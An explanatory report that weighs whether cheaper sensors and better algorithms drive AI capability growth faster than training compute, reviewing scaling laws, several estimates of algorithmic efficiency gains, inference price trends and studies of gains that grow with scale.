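# Sensor Costs, Algorithms and Compute as Drivers of AI Progress

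## What the claim says and how it can be measured

Nearly all the AI systems that people now use are built with machine learning. A developer sets up a mathematical model with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and runs examples through it, such as text, photographs or recordings from a robot arm. In this stage, called training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step so that the model makes fewer errors on the examples. Using the trained model on new inputs is called inference.

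How well an AI model performs depends on its training data, the algorithms used and the amount of compute used to train it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls these three inputs the "AI triad". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names them as the drivers of progress in the most advanced systems, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the long-run rise in capabilities to them.

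None of these lists includes sensors. A less common claim is that cheaper sensors and better algorithms together make AI capabilities improve faster than growth in computing power would alone. A sensor is any device that turns a physical quantity into data, such as a camera, a microphone or a lidar unit, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

"Faster than computing power alone" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may be useless for another.

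On the additive reading, AI progresses faster when sensors, algorithms and compute all improve than when only compute improves. This is close to a truism, because it holds if either sensors or algorithms help at all and the other does no harm. It is easy to show that algorithms help, so the additive reading would be true even if sensors contributed nothing. OpenAI probably trained its model GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions.

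The share reading is that sensors and algorithms together account for more of the progress so far than compute does. That could easily be false even if sensors and algorithms both helped.

On the frozen-compute reading, the claim is that AI would improve faster if sensors and algorithms kept improving but computing power stopped growing than if computing power kept growing but sensors and algorithms stopped improving. Neither situation exists, so any evidence for the claim has to be indirect.

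### Putting compute and algorithms in one unit

Comparing the factors requires a common unit. Researchers mostly use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Compute is a good yardstick because its effect on performance is unusually regular. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes scaling laws as empirical findings that formalise the link between more training compute and better performance. In its simplest form, a scaling law is a curve, L = A / C^k, where L is the model's error, C is training compute, and A and k are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If k were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut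 the remaining error by another 11%. Because equal multiples of compute give equal proportional improvements, people in this field count compute in orders of magnitude (OOM), meaning factors of ten.

Error on a test set doesn't directly measure the ability to do useful work, but the link to broader tests seems to hold reasonably well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 study by Owen, which found that average benchmark performance is fairly predictable from compute.

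Suppose a new training method uses 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a model as good as the old method would have produced with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, and the developer who uses it has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer's compute budget were also five times larger than last year's, effective compute would have grown fifteenfold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute in this sense as its main input, combining hardware and algorithmic contributions in a single number.

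Algorithmic progress here means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. For example, OpenAI tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Many published estimates also include gains from better data. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI development, therefore uses the term "software progress" instead, which is meant to cover both better algorithms and better data.

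Quoting a single compute-equivalent gain of 3 assumes that the new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which the newsletter post acknowledges is a simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities. If the old method could not have reached a capability with any amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain for that capability has no finite value.

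Epoch AI skips the conversion and tracks capabilities directly with its Capabilities Index, which summarises how models perform across many benchmarks. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard puts the growth of the best score at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The difference reflects both a new method and extra compute, because reasoning models also use more compute each time somebody runs them, and an index of results cannot separate the two.

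### How fast compute grows, and how much of that is money

*Trends in AI* (November 2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced at any given time, has grown 5× a year since 2020. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over that period, compute among the top five models rose by a factor of roughly 10,000. Epoch AI attributes the growth to developers running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better processors.

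Cheaper computing explains only a small part of this. The performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The cost of training has been rising 3.5× a year. Together, the two rates imply that compute grows 5.2× a year, which is close to the observed rate. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth came from spending more and one quarter from better value. This is rough arithmetic, since the price series starts three years after the compute series, but the size of the difference does not depend on the details. Six years at 1.49× a year would have given frontier developers about 11 times more compute for the same money, while the compute they used grew 10,000-fold.

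"Computing power alone" can refer to chip prices or to the amount of compute used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a range of 2× to 6× a year for algorithmic improvement from a 2024 study. If the rate is 3×, algorithms are improving much faster than chip prices but clearly more slowly than training compute is growing. The claims that algorithms have improved faster than hardware and that compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved may therefore both be true on the same data.

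For the share reading, the right comparison is with total training compute, because a model's performance depends on the operations used to train it, whatever they cost. Prices measure what a fixed budget can buy, which depends on both hardware and algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, because chips became better value and methods became more efficient.

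### When the inputs depend on each other

To show how the readings differ, let c be the yearly growth in training compute, a the yearly gain from algorithms and s the yearly gain from sensors, all in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Gains that multiply are added on this scale, so total yearly progress is c + a + s.

Under the additive reading, the claim is that c + a + s is greater than c, which is true whenever a + s is positive. Under the share reading, the claim is that a + s is greater than c. The frozen-compute reading would give the same inequality as the share reading if the inputs did not influence each other, because freezing compute would remove c and leave a + s unchanged.

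Algorithms and compute influence each other. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that better hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms is therefore a consequence of more compute, and holding compute fixed would reduce algorithmic progress too.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer short of advanced chips because of export controls, used 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model. Meta used about 30.84 million, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes DeepSeek's strong results to algorithmic improvements, which seems to support the frozen-compute reading. But it adds that the most effective of those improvements work best at large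 scale. A developer with far less compute than DeepSeek would have gained less from them.

Recent history also provides some evidence. In its newsletter post, Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. This is somewhat at odds with a trend of 5× growth a year, although an average since 2020 can include a slow year. Epoch AI suggests that better data is the likelier explanation. If the observation is correct, progress does not stop as soon as compute stops growing. But it doesn't show how much more compute would help without better methods. Testing that directly would require training a model with outdated methods at the largest scale now possible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at around $500 million. Nobody is likely to pay that for a model they expect to be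 mediocre. Researchers therefore run small experiments and extrapolate, or try to infer the answer statistically from existing models.

The statistical approach can also obscure the contribution of sensors. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* divides the credit for progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. It uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Any help from better or cheaper cameras would be included in the data term.

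### Where sensors enter

The OECD's *The technical landscape*, a chapter of a 2019 book on AI policy, separates the process that builds a model from the process that uses it. Sensors can affect both. Their recordings can serve as training data while the model is being built, and they supply the finished model with its input. The model learns only from the training data, so a sharper camera on a finished system may well improve the results without changing the model's weights.

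Such improvements to a finished system can be large. *AI Should Sense Better, Not Just Scale Bigger* (Baek et al., 2025) argues that systems should adjust exposure, sensitivity and similar settings as they operate, much as a pupil widens in the dark, and presents this as an alternative to ever larger models and datasets. *Task driven sensing with coarse to fine glimpse based active perception* describes a sensor that a computer steers around an image in successive glimpses. The sensor improved existing object detectors by up to 90%, and small detectors that used it performed as well as large ones or, in difficult cases, better.

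The sensor loosely substitutes for extra compute, but "up to 90%" is the best case for detection performance and does not translate into a saving in training FLOP. Both works are about sensing more cleverly, not about the price of sensors.

A fall in sensor prices makes models learn more only if people respond by installing more sensors, the sensors record something that existing datasets lack, and somebody keeps the recordings, prepares them and trains on them. But *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (2024) describes sensors that run a small machine-learning model on their own chip, so they need not stream everything they collect to a data centre. Such devices could become extremely common while adding little to anyone's training set.

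How much sensor costs matter also depends on the type of AI. People typed most of the text that language models train on, and cheaper lidar would not add to it. For robots, additional recordings could plausibly matter a good deal. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) says that training data for action in the physical world are neither readily available nor easy to generate.

Many published estimates of algorithmic gains can be compared with 5× a year, though they are very uncertain. There seem to be no equivalent estimates for sensors, so s in the notation above has no measured value. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) calls the trade-offs between power, mass, sensing and computing "poorly understood", particularly in their effect on learning.

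### Who has come close to making the claim

No publication seems to state the full joint claim, including the comparison with compute, though a modest search could easily miss one. The OECD chapter probably comes closest. It says that the data available to AI systems grows as sensors become better, smaller and cheaper, and that "the result" is significant progress in computer vision, autonomous vehicles and robotics, natural language processing, and language learning. The chapter offers no measurement to support this, and the paragraph just before it credits big data, cloud computing and machine learning. Cheap sensors are also an odd explanation for progress in the two language fields, unless one has microphones and speech in mind.

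Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, MIT researchers who wrote a 2014 book on digital technology and the economy, also put sensors among the causes of change. According to MIT's *The Second Machine Age*, an article about the book, falling costs of sensors, storage and computing helped spread digital technology into every part of life. That explains why the technology is everywhere, but not why AI models became more capable.

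American robotics researchers came closer to making the claim in 2016, when Christensen, Okamura and colleagues reported on two workshops about the state of the field in *Next Generation Robotics*. They credit a new level of machine perception to advances in machine learning, large datasets and several low-cost cameras that record distance as well as colour. They attribute much of the progress in driverless cars to improved sensors, new computing platforms and deep learning. This list includes every factor in the claim, but they present compute as one cause among several without weighting them, so it supports only the additive reading. They also complain that abundant data and processing power had so far brought only limited progress in turning data into usable information, which is a reason to doubt that more sensors will automatically produce better AI.

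Gil and Selman (2019) published a broader roadmap three years later, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. In discussing robotics, they say that cameras, radars and lidars have become "smaller, faster, cheaper, and more accurate". They present combining such hardware with advances in machine learning largely as an opportunity that researchers have yet to take. When they explain the recent surge in AI as a whole, they cite massive datasets, large stores of structured knowledge, powerful special-purpose computers and the number of engineers at work, but not sensors.

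## How fast training algorithms have improved

By most central estimates, algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. Frontier training compute grows 5× a year, which is within that range, so whether the share reading looks true can depend on which estimate is used.

The range of estimates has not narrowed much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by 3× to 60× a year. After three years, a developer would need a 27th of the original compute to reach the same performance at the lowest rate, and about one part in 216,000 at the highest.

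Almost all the evidence is observational. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from data on existing models and seldom retrain old ones. For each model they need the training compute, the release date and some measure of capability. Epoch AI notes that the compute is often secret and that few tests stay useful for long, because models soon reach the top score.

### Following one score through time

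In the simpler method, researchers choose a fixed score and find the models that reach it. They select each model that did so with less training compute than any earlier one, and plot these models by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line through them is the rate of progress.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate:

yearly reduction = (older model's compute ÷ newer model's compute)^(12 ÷ months between releases)

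Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. If we treat the two as equally capable, the compute needed to reach that capability fell by a factor of 10^(12/7.5), or about 40, per year.

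The same formula can give nonsense. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed similarly with around 5× less training compute. Over a year, that rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which is far faster than algorithms actually improved. xAI probably used more compute than the best available methods required, so the formula counts a difference between two companies as a month of progress.

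Short gaps also magnify errors in the compute figures. If one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly rate is off by a factor of 3 when the gap is 7.5 months and by a factor of 4,096 when it is one month.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI re-implemented popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year, or a halving of the compute needed every 15 months, which is faster than Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years).

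The rate depends on the task, though. Hernandez and Brown also found that a transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61× less compute, an improvement of nearly 4× a year over three years. They suggested that if efficiency only doubled every five years, it would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

### Fitting an equation to many models

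The other method uses models that reached different scores. Researchers write an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date, then find the constants that best fit the records. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the improvement associated with the date after accounting for size and data.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next piece of text in three standard collections, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They gathered over 400 models and had enough information to use about 231 of them.

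They began with a scaling law that separates size from data:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model reduces the first term, and more text reduces the second. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the date. In the fitted equation, a 2020 model with a billion weights behaves like a somewhat larger model from 2015.

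Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. As a made-up example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a nearly 3× reduction each year.

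The uncertainty around that number differs between versions of the paper. The preprint gives 8.4 months for the preferred equation, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The NeurIPS conference version, which has the same title, gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pool several versions of the equation, they get 7.5 months, with a wider interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The abstract rounds this interval to 2 to 22 months and labels it 90%, while the body of the paper labels it 95%.

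Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data. That interval runs from 1.5× a year (halving every 22 months) to 64× a year (halving every 2 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, which matches the preprint's narrower interval.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the central figure. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, it implies an algorithmic gain equivalent to about 22,000× more compute, but Ho and colleagues never observe a gain of even 10,000× in their data. Progress may also have come in jumps. They estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about 7× more compute (with an interval from 3× to 46×), or nearly two years of average progress. Splitting the data at 2017 gives a clearly faster rate afterwards, but splitting it at other years makes little difference, and they don't see strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

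Their estimate also leaves out post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and post-training is the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or to reason. The estimate does include better training data, because the equation cannot separate better text from better use of the same text.

### Higher estimates since 2025

Predicting the next piece of text is a narrow test, and newer estimates use benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds that difficulty. Because many models were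 tested on several of the benchmarks, the scale can be used to compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k they needed models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, met the requirement and gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, b is whatever part of a model's capability its compute does not explain. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k turns this into a saving in compute: e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

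The estimate depends almost entirely on k. The Llama 2 models' k of 0.20 implies an improvement of about 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models' k of 0.12 implies about 20×. A lower k gives a higher estimate because if extra compute seems to help only a little, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues doubt the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1× to 50× a year. Their central estimate also rises to 9× if they track the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones.

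Scher's larger study, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), went back to following fixed scores. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute data from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a range of benchmarks. Scher drew a separate trend line for each of a dozen score levels. The median line shows the training compute needed to reach a given score falling 16× a year. The 60× in the title is an average in which Scher gave some levels more weight than others, partly by judgement.

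Scher does not treat either figure as final, which makes sense because individual levels range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. After also considering earlier work, Scher expects about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher measures what the title calls "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. This may be faster than progress at the frontier, because once a strong model exists, others know that its results are possible and can train smaller models on its outputs. The claim about sensors and algorithms mainly concerns how quickly the best systems improve, so a high catch-up rate supports it only indirectly.

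In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both statistical studies, reviewed the evidence in the Epoch AI newsletter post. His best guess for the rate of improvement was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and he warned that his guess might change from one day to the next. His review also includes a 2025 estimate of 3× a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

The table puts these results in the same unit.

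| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed score, image recognition | 1.7× | Single comparison |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Fitted equation | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference abstract | Fitted equation | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
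| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama generations) |
| Scher, for MIRI | Fixed scores, then judgement | 16× median, 20× judgement | 2× to 200× (80%, judgement) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Every interval in the table includes 5× a year, the growth rate of frontier training compute. Therefore, no single study here can show whether algorithms have improved faster or more slowly than compute has grown.

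### Do differences between developers distort the estimates?

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is hard to believe and could bias the result in either direction.

If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The equation includes dataset size but not the quality of each developer's methods, so it attributes some of the benefit of better methods to data. Because datasets have grown over time, the equation then attributes too much of the improvement over time to larger datasets and too little to algorithmic progress, which it measures by date.

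The estimate could instead be too high. A developer with better methods might already be ahead of its competitors and see no reason to pay for a huge dataset, in which case better methods would be correlated with less data.

Whitfill ran simulations with the study's actual dataset sizes and dates to see how large the effect could be, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fitted rate was only 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking these exact numbers seriously, since they depend on an assumption about how much developers differ.

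Some evidence suggests that the real bias is toward overestimating progress. The exponent β, which describes how quickly error falls with more data, was about 0.37 in experiments that held methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast.

Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn a halving every 8 months into a halving every six years, or an improvement of about 1.1× a year, which is slower than Hernandez and Brown's estimate. But Whitfill presents the calculation as a first pass, and it covers only the data half of the equation. Ho and colleagues think the scale of the models in their dataset explains the low exponent, and the experiments differ from their study in many other ways.

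In the newsletter post, Ho accepts that the objection is potentially devastating for the 2024 estimate. He still believes in a rate of several times a year because different approaches support it. For example, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the company's earlier GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. From the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores, Epoch AI infers progress of 2× to 5× a year. Because both models come from OpenAI, differences between developers can't explain the result.

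The 2025 benchmark study also avoids part of the problem, since it estimates the benefit of compute only from models that share the same methods. But this makes the estimate depend on twelve Llama models. Whitfill would prefer experiments, or an event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their methods.

### Inefficient models and training for the test

One critic argued that Scher's result was driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, very large models whose developers had probably used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used more compute than necessary, the progress made by later models will look larger than it was.

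Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from about 60× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that removing the two models still changed the average noticeably. Missing models may also affect the results. OpenAI's o1 might have matched Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out because there was no reliable compute figure for it. Including it could have made the line at that level less steep.

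Scher and the critic disagreed less than it seemed from their argument. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 20× between September 2025 and September 2026. The critic's forecast for nearly the same score implied a fall of about 13×.

Any estimate that uses benchmarks may overstate how fast algorithms have improved, because developers can train for the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain, and test questions can leak into training data. A newer model may then match an older one on the benchmark while being worse at most other things. Scher agrees this is an important limitation. Ho thinks it should make us only slightly more sceptical, because models generalise to some extent beyond the tests, though he says he cannot quantify this.

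The evidence seems good enough to support the claim that progress is well above 1× a year, but it is a weaker basis for choosing between 5× and 15×. Studies using different approaches have found fast progress, but Scher's study and the 2025 benchmark study both rely on data from Epoch AI, so they may share some errors.

### What reasoning models added

The estimates from recent years are mostly higher than those for 2012 to 2023, and reasoning models may be one cause. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought a compute-equivalent gain of about 10× on benchmarks such as GPQA (doctoral-level science questions) and MATH (competition math problems). A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues found that individual post-training improvements usually brought gains of 5× to 30×.

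These are one-off gains, but they are easy to mistake for yearly rates in a study of a short period. Suppose algorithms normally improve 3× a year and a new technique adds a single gain of 10×. The average improvement would be about 9.5× a year over the two years around its introduction, but less than 4× a year over ten years. An estimate could therefore be correct for 2023 to 2025 and still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

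Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose faster with reasoning models than without them, which also fits the idea that reasoning mattered. The timing is less clear, because the acceleration that Ho and colleagues detected in their 2025 data began in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. The yearly gain in capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Either something else had already sped progress up, or the method cannot date the change precisely. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

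Nobody has a good estimate of how much compute better post-training methods save each year, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training. Epoch AI found one figure, 3× a year, from Anthropic, which calls the estimate informal and does not explain it.

Measuring only training compute also makes reasoning models look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the extra computation they do in use. In Scher's pair of Alibaba models, the newer one needed a tenth of the training compute but costs more to run, because its price per token is about the same and it generates far more tokens before answering.

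### Training efficiency and the price of running a model

Falling prices for AI services are therefore a different kind of evidence, because the price of running a model depends on its developer's profit margin and chip costs as well as on how much computation each answer takes. A developer can even make a model cheaper to run by making training less efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a trade-off in which training a small model for much longer than usual can cut the computation per answer roughly tenfold but uses 10 to 100 times more training compute.

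Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a model through a whole benchmark. This accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per word but produce many words. They multiplied the amount of text each model took in and produced by the lowest available price, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the price of reaching a given score changed over time, mainly using models that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

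The price of a given score fell about 5× a year on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA (90% interval: 2.4× to 11.5×), and about 12× a year on practice problems for a mathematics competition. The estimate for a test of software repairs was also about 5× a year, but it was based on so few models that the interval includes price increases.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep profit margins small. Prices for these models fell about 4.6× a year on both the science and the mathematics test. The researchers divided this by the improvement in chip prices, about 1.4× a year, and attributed the remaining factor of about 3× to algorithms.

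*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the similarity to the pre-training estimates as agreement between two ways of measuring efficiency, and gives the price-based figure half the weight in its combined estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues use all open-weight models instead of only the competitive ones, the adjusted figure for the science test is 0.85× a year, with an interval of 0.4× to 1.7×, which shows no improvement from algorithms. They argue, plausibly, that many of those models were built for other purposes, but the 3× figure still applies only to the best-value models.

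Running the record-holding model on these benchmarks, by contrast, has become between 3× and 18× more expensive each year, as models have grown and begun to reason at greater length. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for that spending, the upward trend in GPQA Diamond scores among the best-value models fell by about half, so extra spending explains a good deal of the recent progress on that test. It explains little of the progress on the mathematics and software tests, where the trend fell much less.

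## Algorithmic gains that grow with compute

The newsletter post from Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that algorithms and compute are separate causes of progress, as the estimates so far assume. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At the post's best guess of 10× a year, algorithms would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs, and it is hard to see where a millionfold gain could have come from.

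Better training data may explain part of it. Some methods may also save more compute as developers use more of it. If so, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after the last important invention because compute budgets keep growing.

### Why a gain can grow

To see how a compute-equivalent gain can depend on scale, we need to compare two scaling laws.

No model can predict text perfectly, because people don't write predictably, so some error remains however much compute goes into training. The rest is the reducible error. Suppose it follows kC^(−a) for an old method and k'C^(−a') for a new one, where C is training compute and the other letters are constants. Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain, so that the new method with C/f(C) does as well as the old method with C. Then

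kC^(−a) = k'(C / f(C))^(−a')

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (k/k')^(1/a') · C^(1 − a/a')

If a and a' are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If a' is larger, the new method's error falls faster as compute increases, and the gain grows.

As a made-up example, suppose a is 0.06, a' is 0.08, and the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The exponent on C is then 1/4, so the gain rises tenfold whenever the old method's compute rises 10,000-fold. The new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and a hundredth at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a test of both at 10¹⁶ FLOP would show no reason to switch.

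C here is the old method's budget. Frontier developers use the new method, so it is often more convenient to start from their budget, B. The old method would need (k/k')^(1/a) · B^(a'/a − 1) times as much compute to match the new method. In the example, the exponent on B is 1/3, so the gain rises tenfold with every thousandfold increase in B.

### Retraining old methods on a small scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained models using old methods, which most researchers in this area avoid doing. They began with ablations, undoing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Their test model was a transformer with 3.6 million weights, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2.

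Most of the innovations saved little compute. Moving the normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range) from after each block to before each block saved 1.87×. The now standard way of adjusting weights during training saved 1.67× over an older one. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) saved 1.17×. Different schedules for changing the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

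The gains also overlap, so tests that remove one component at a time exaggerate what each contributed. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts a total gain of 3.55×, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

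The largest change they tested was the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the transformer. The LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017, reads text one word at a time while keeping a running memory. Together, all the tested changes gave a gain of 7.9× at small scale, less than the 21.7× predicted from the separate results. Spread over 2012 to 2023, 7.9× is about 1.2× a year, lower than every estimate in the table above.

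To see what happens at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text, tuning the size of the training steps separately for each. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the four later changes undone, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

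These exponents imply that when the transformer's training compute rises tenfold, its gain over the LSTM becomes about 2.4 times larger. The modern transformer's gain over the older transformer becomes only about 1.1 times larger, so the four later changes reduce the compute needed by a nearly constant factor.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who also found that error falls faster with scale for transformers than for LSTMs. But a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which they also cite, found that several designs, including one that mixed LSTM and transformer components, benefited similarly from more data.

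### From small runs to a factor of thousands

The second scale-dependent change is in how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with the number of weights growing in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of text to C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who named their model Chinchilla, found that weights and text should grow at about the same rate.

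Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the 2020 rule. They did not test this with experiments. By their formula, the waste is almost nothing near 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ and about 7 at 10²³. Developers can adopt the Chinchilla rule for free, but those with small compute budgets gain very little from it.

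Extrapolating both effects to the compute that leading models used in 2023, and including the smaller changes, gives a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of roughly 1,270, or 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of 1.33× from the four later changes and 2× from mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network runs for each word. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× from other studies.

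A gain of 3,360× in eleven years is about 2.1× a year. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000×, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Innovations left out of the experiments could account for some of it, as could better data.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The first version put the gain at 6.28× at small scale and 6,930× by 2023, and much of the commentary still uses those numbers. The revision halved the extrapolated total, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it in both versions.

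### The same models can show fast progress or none

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. For example, a series of modern transformers could share the same mixture-of-experts design, with each model trained using more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year in the first version's calculation, while their gain over ordinary transformers would stay at 2×, implying no progress. Both results would be correct, even though no new algorithms were invented while the series was being trained.

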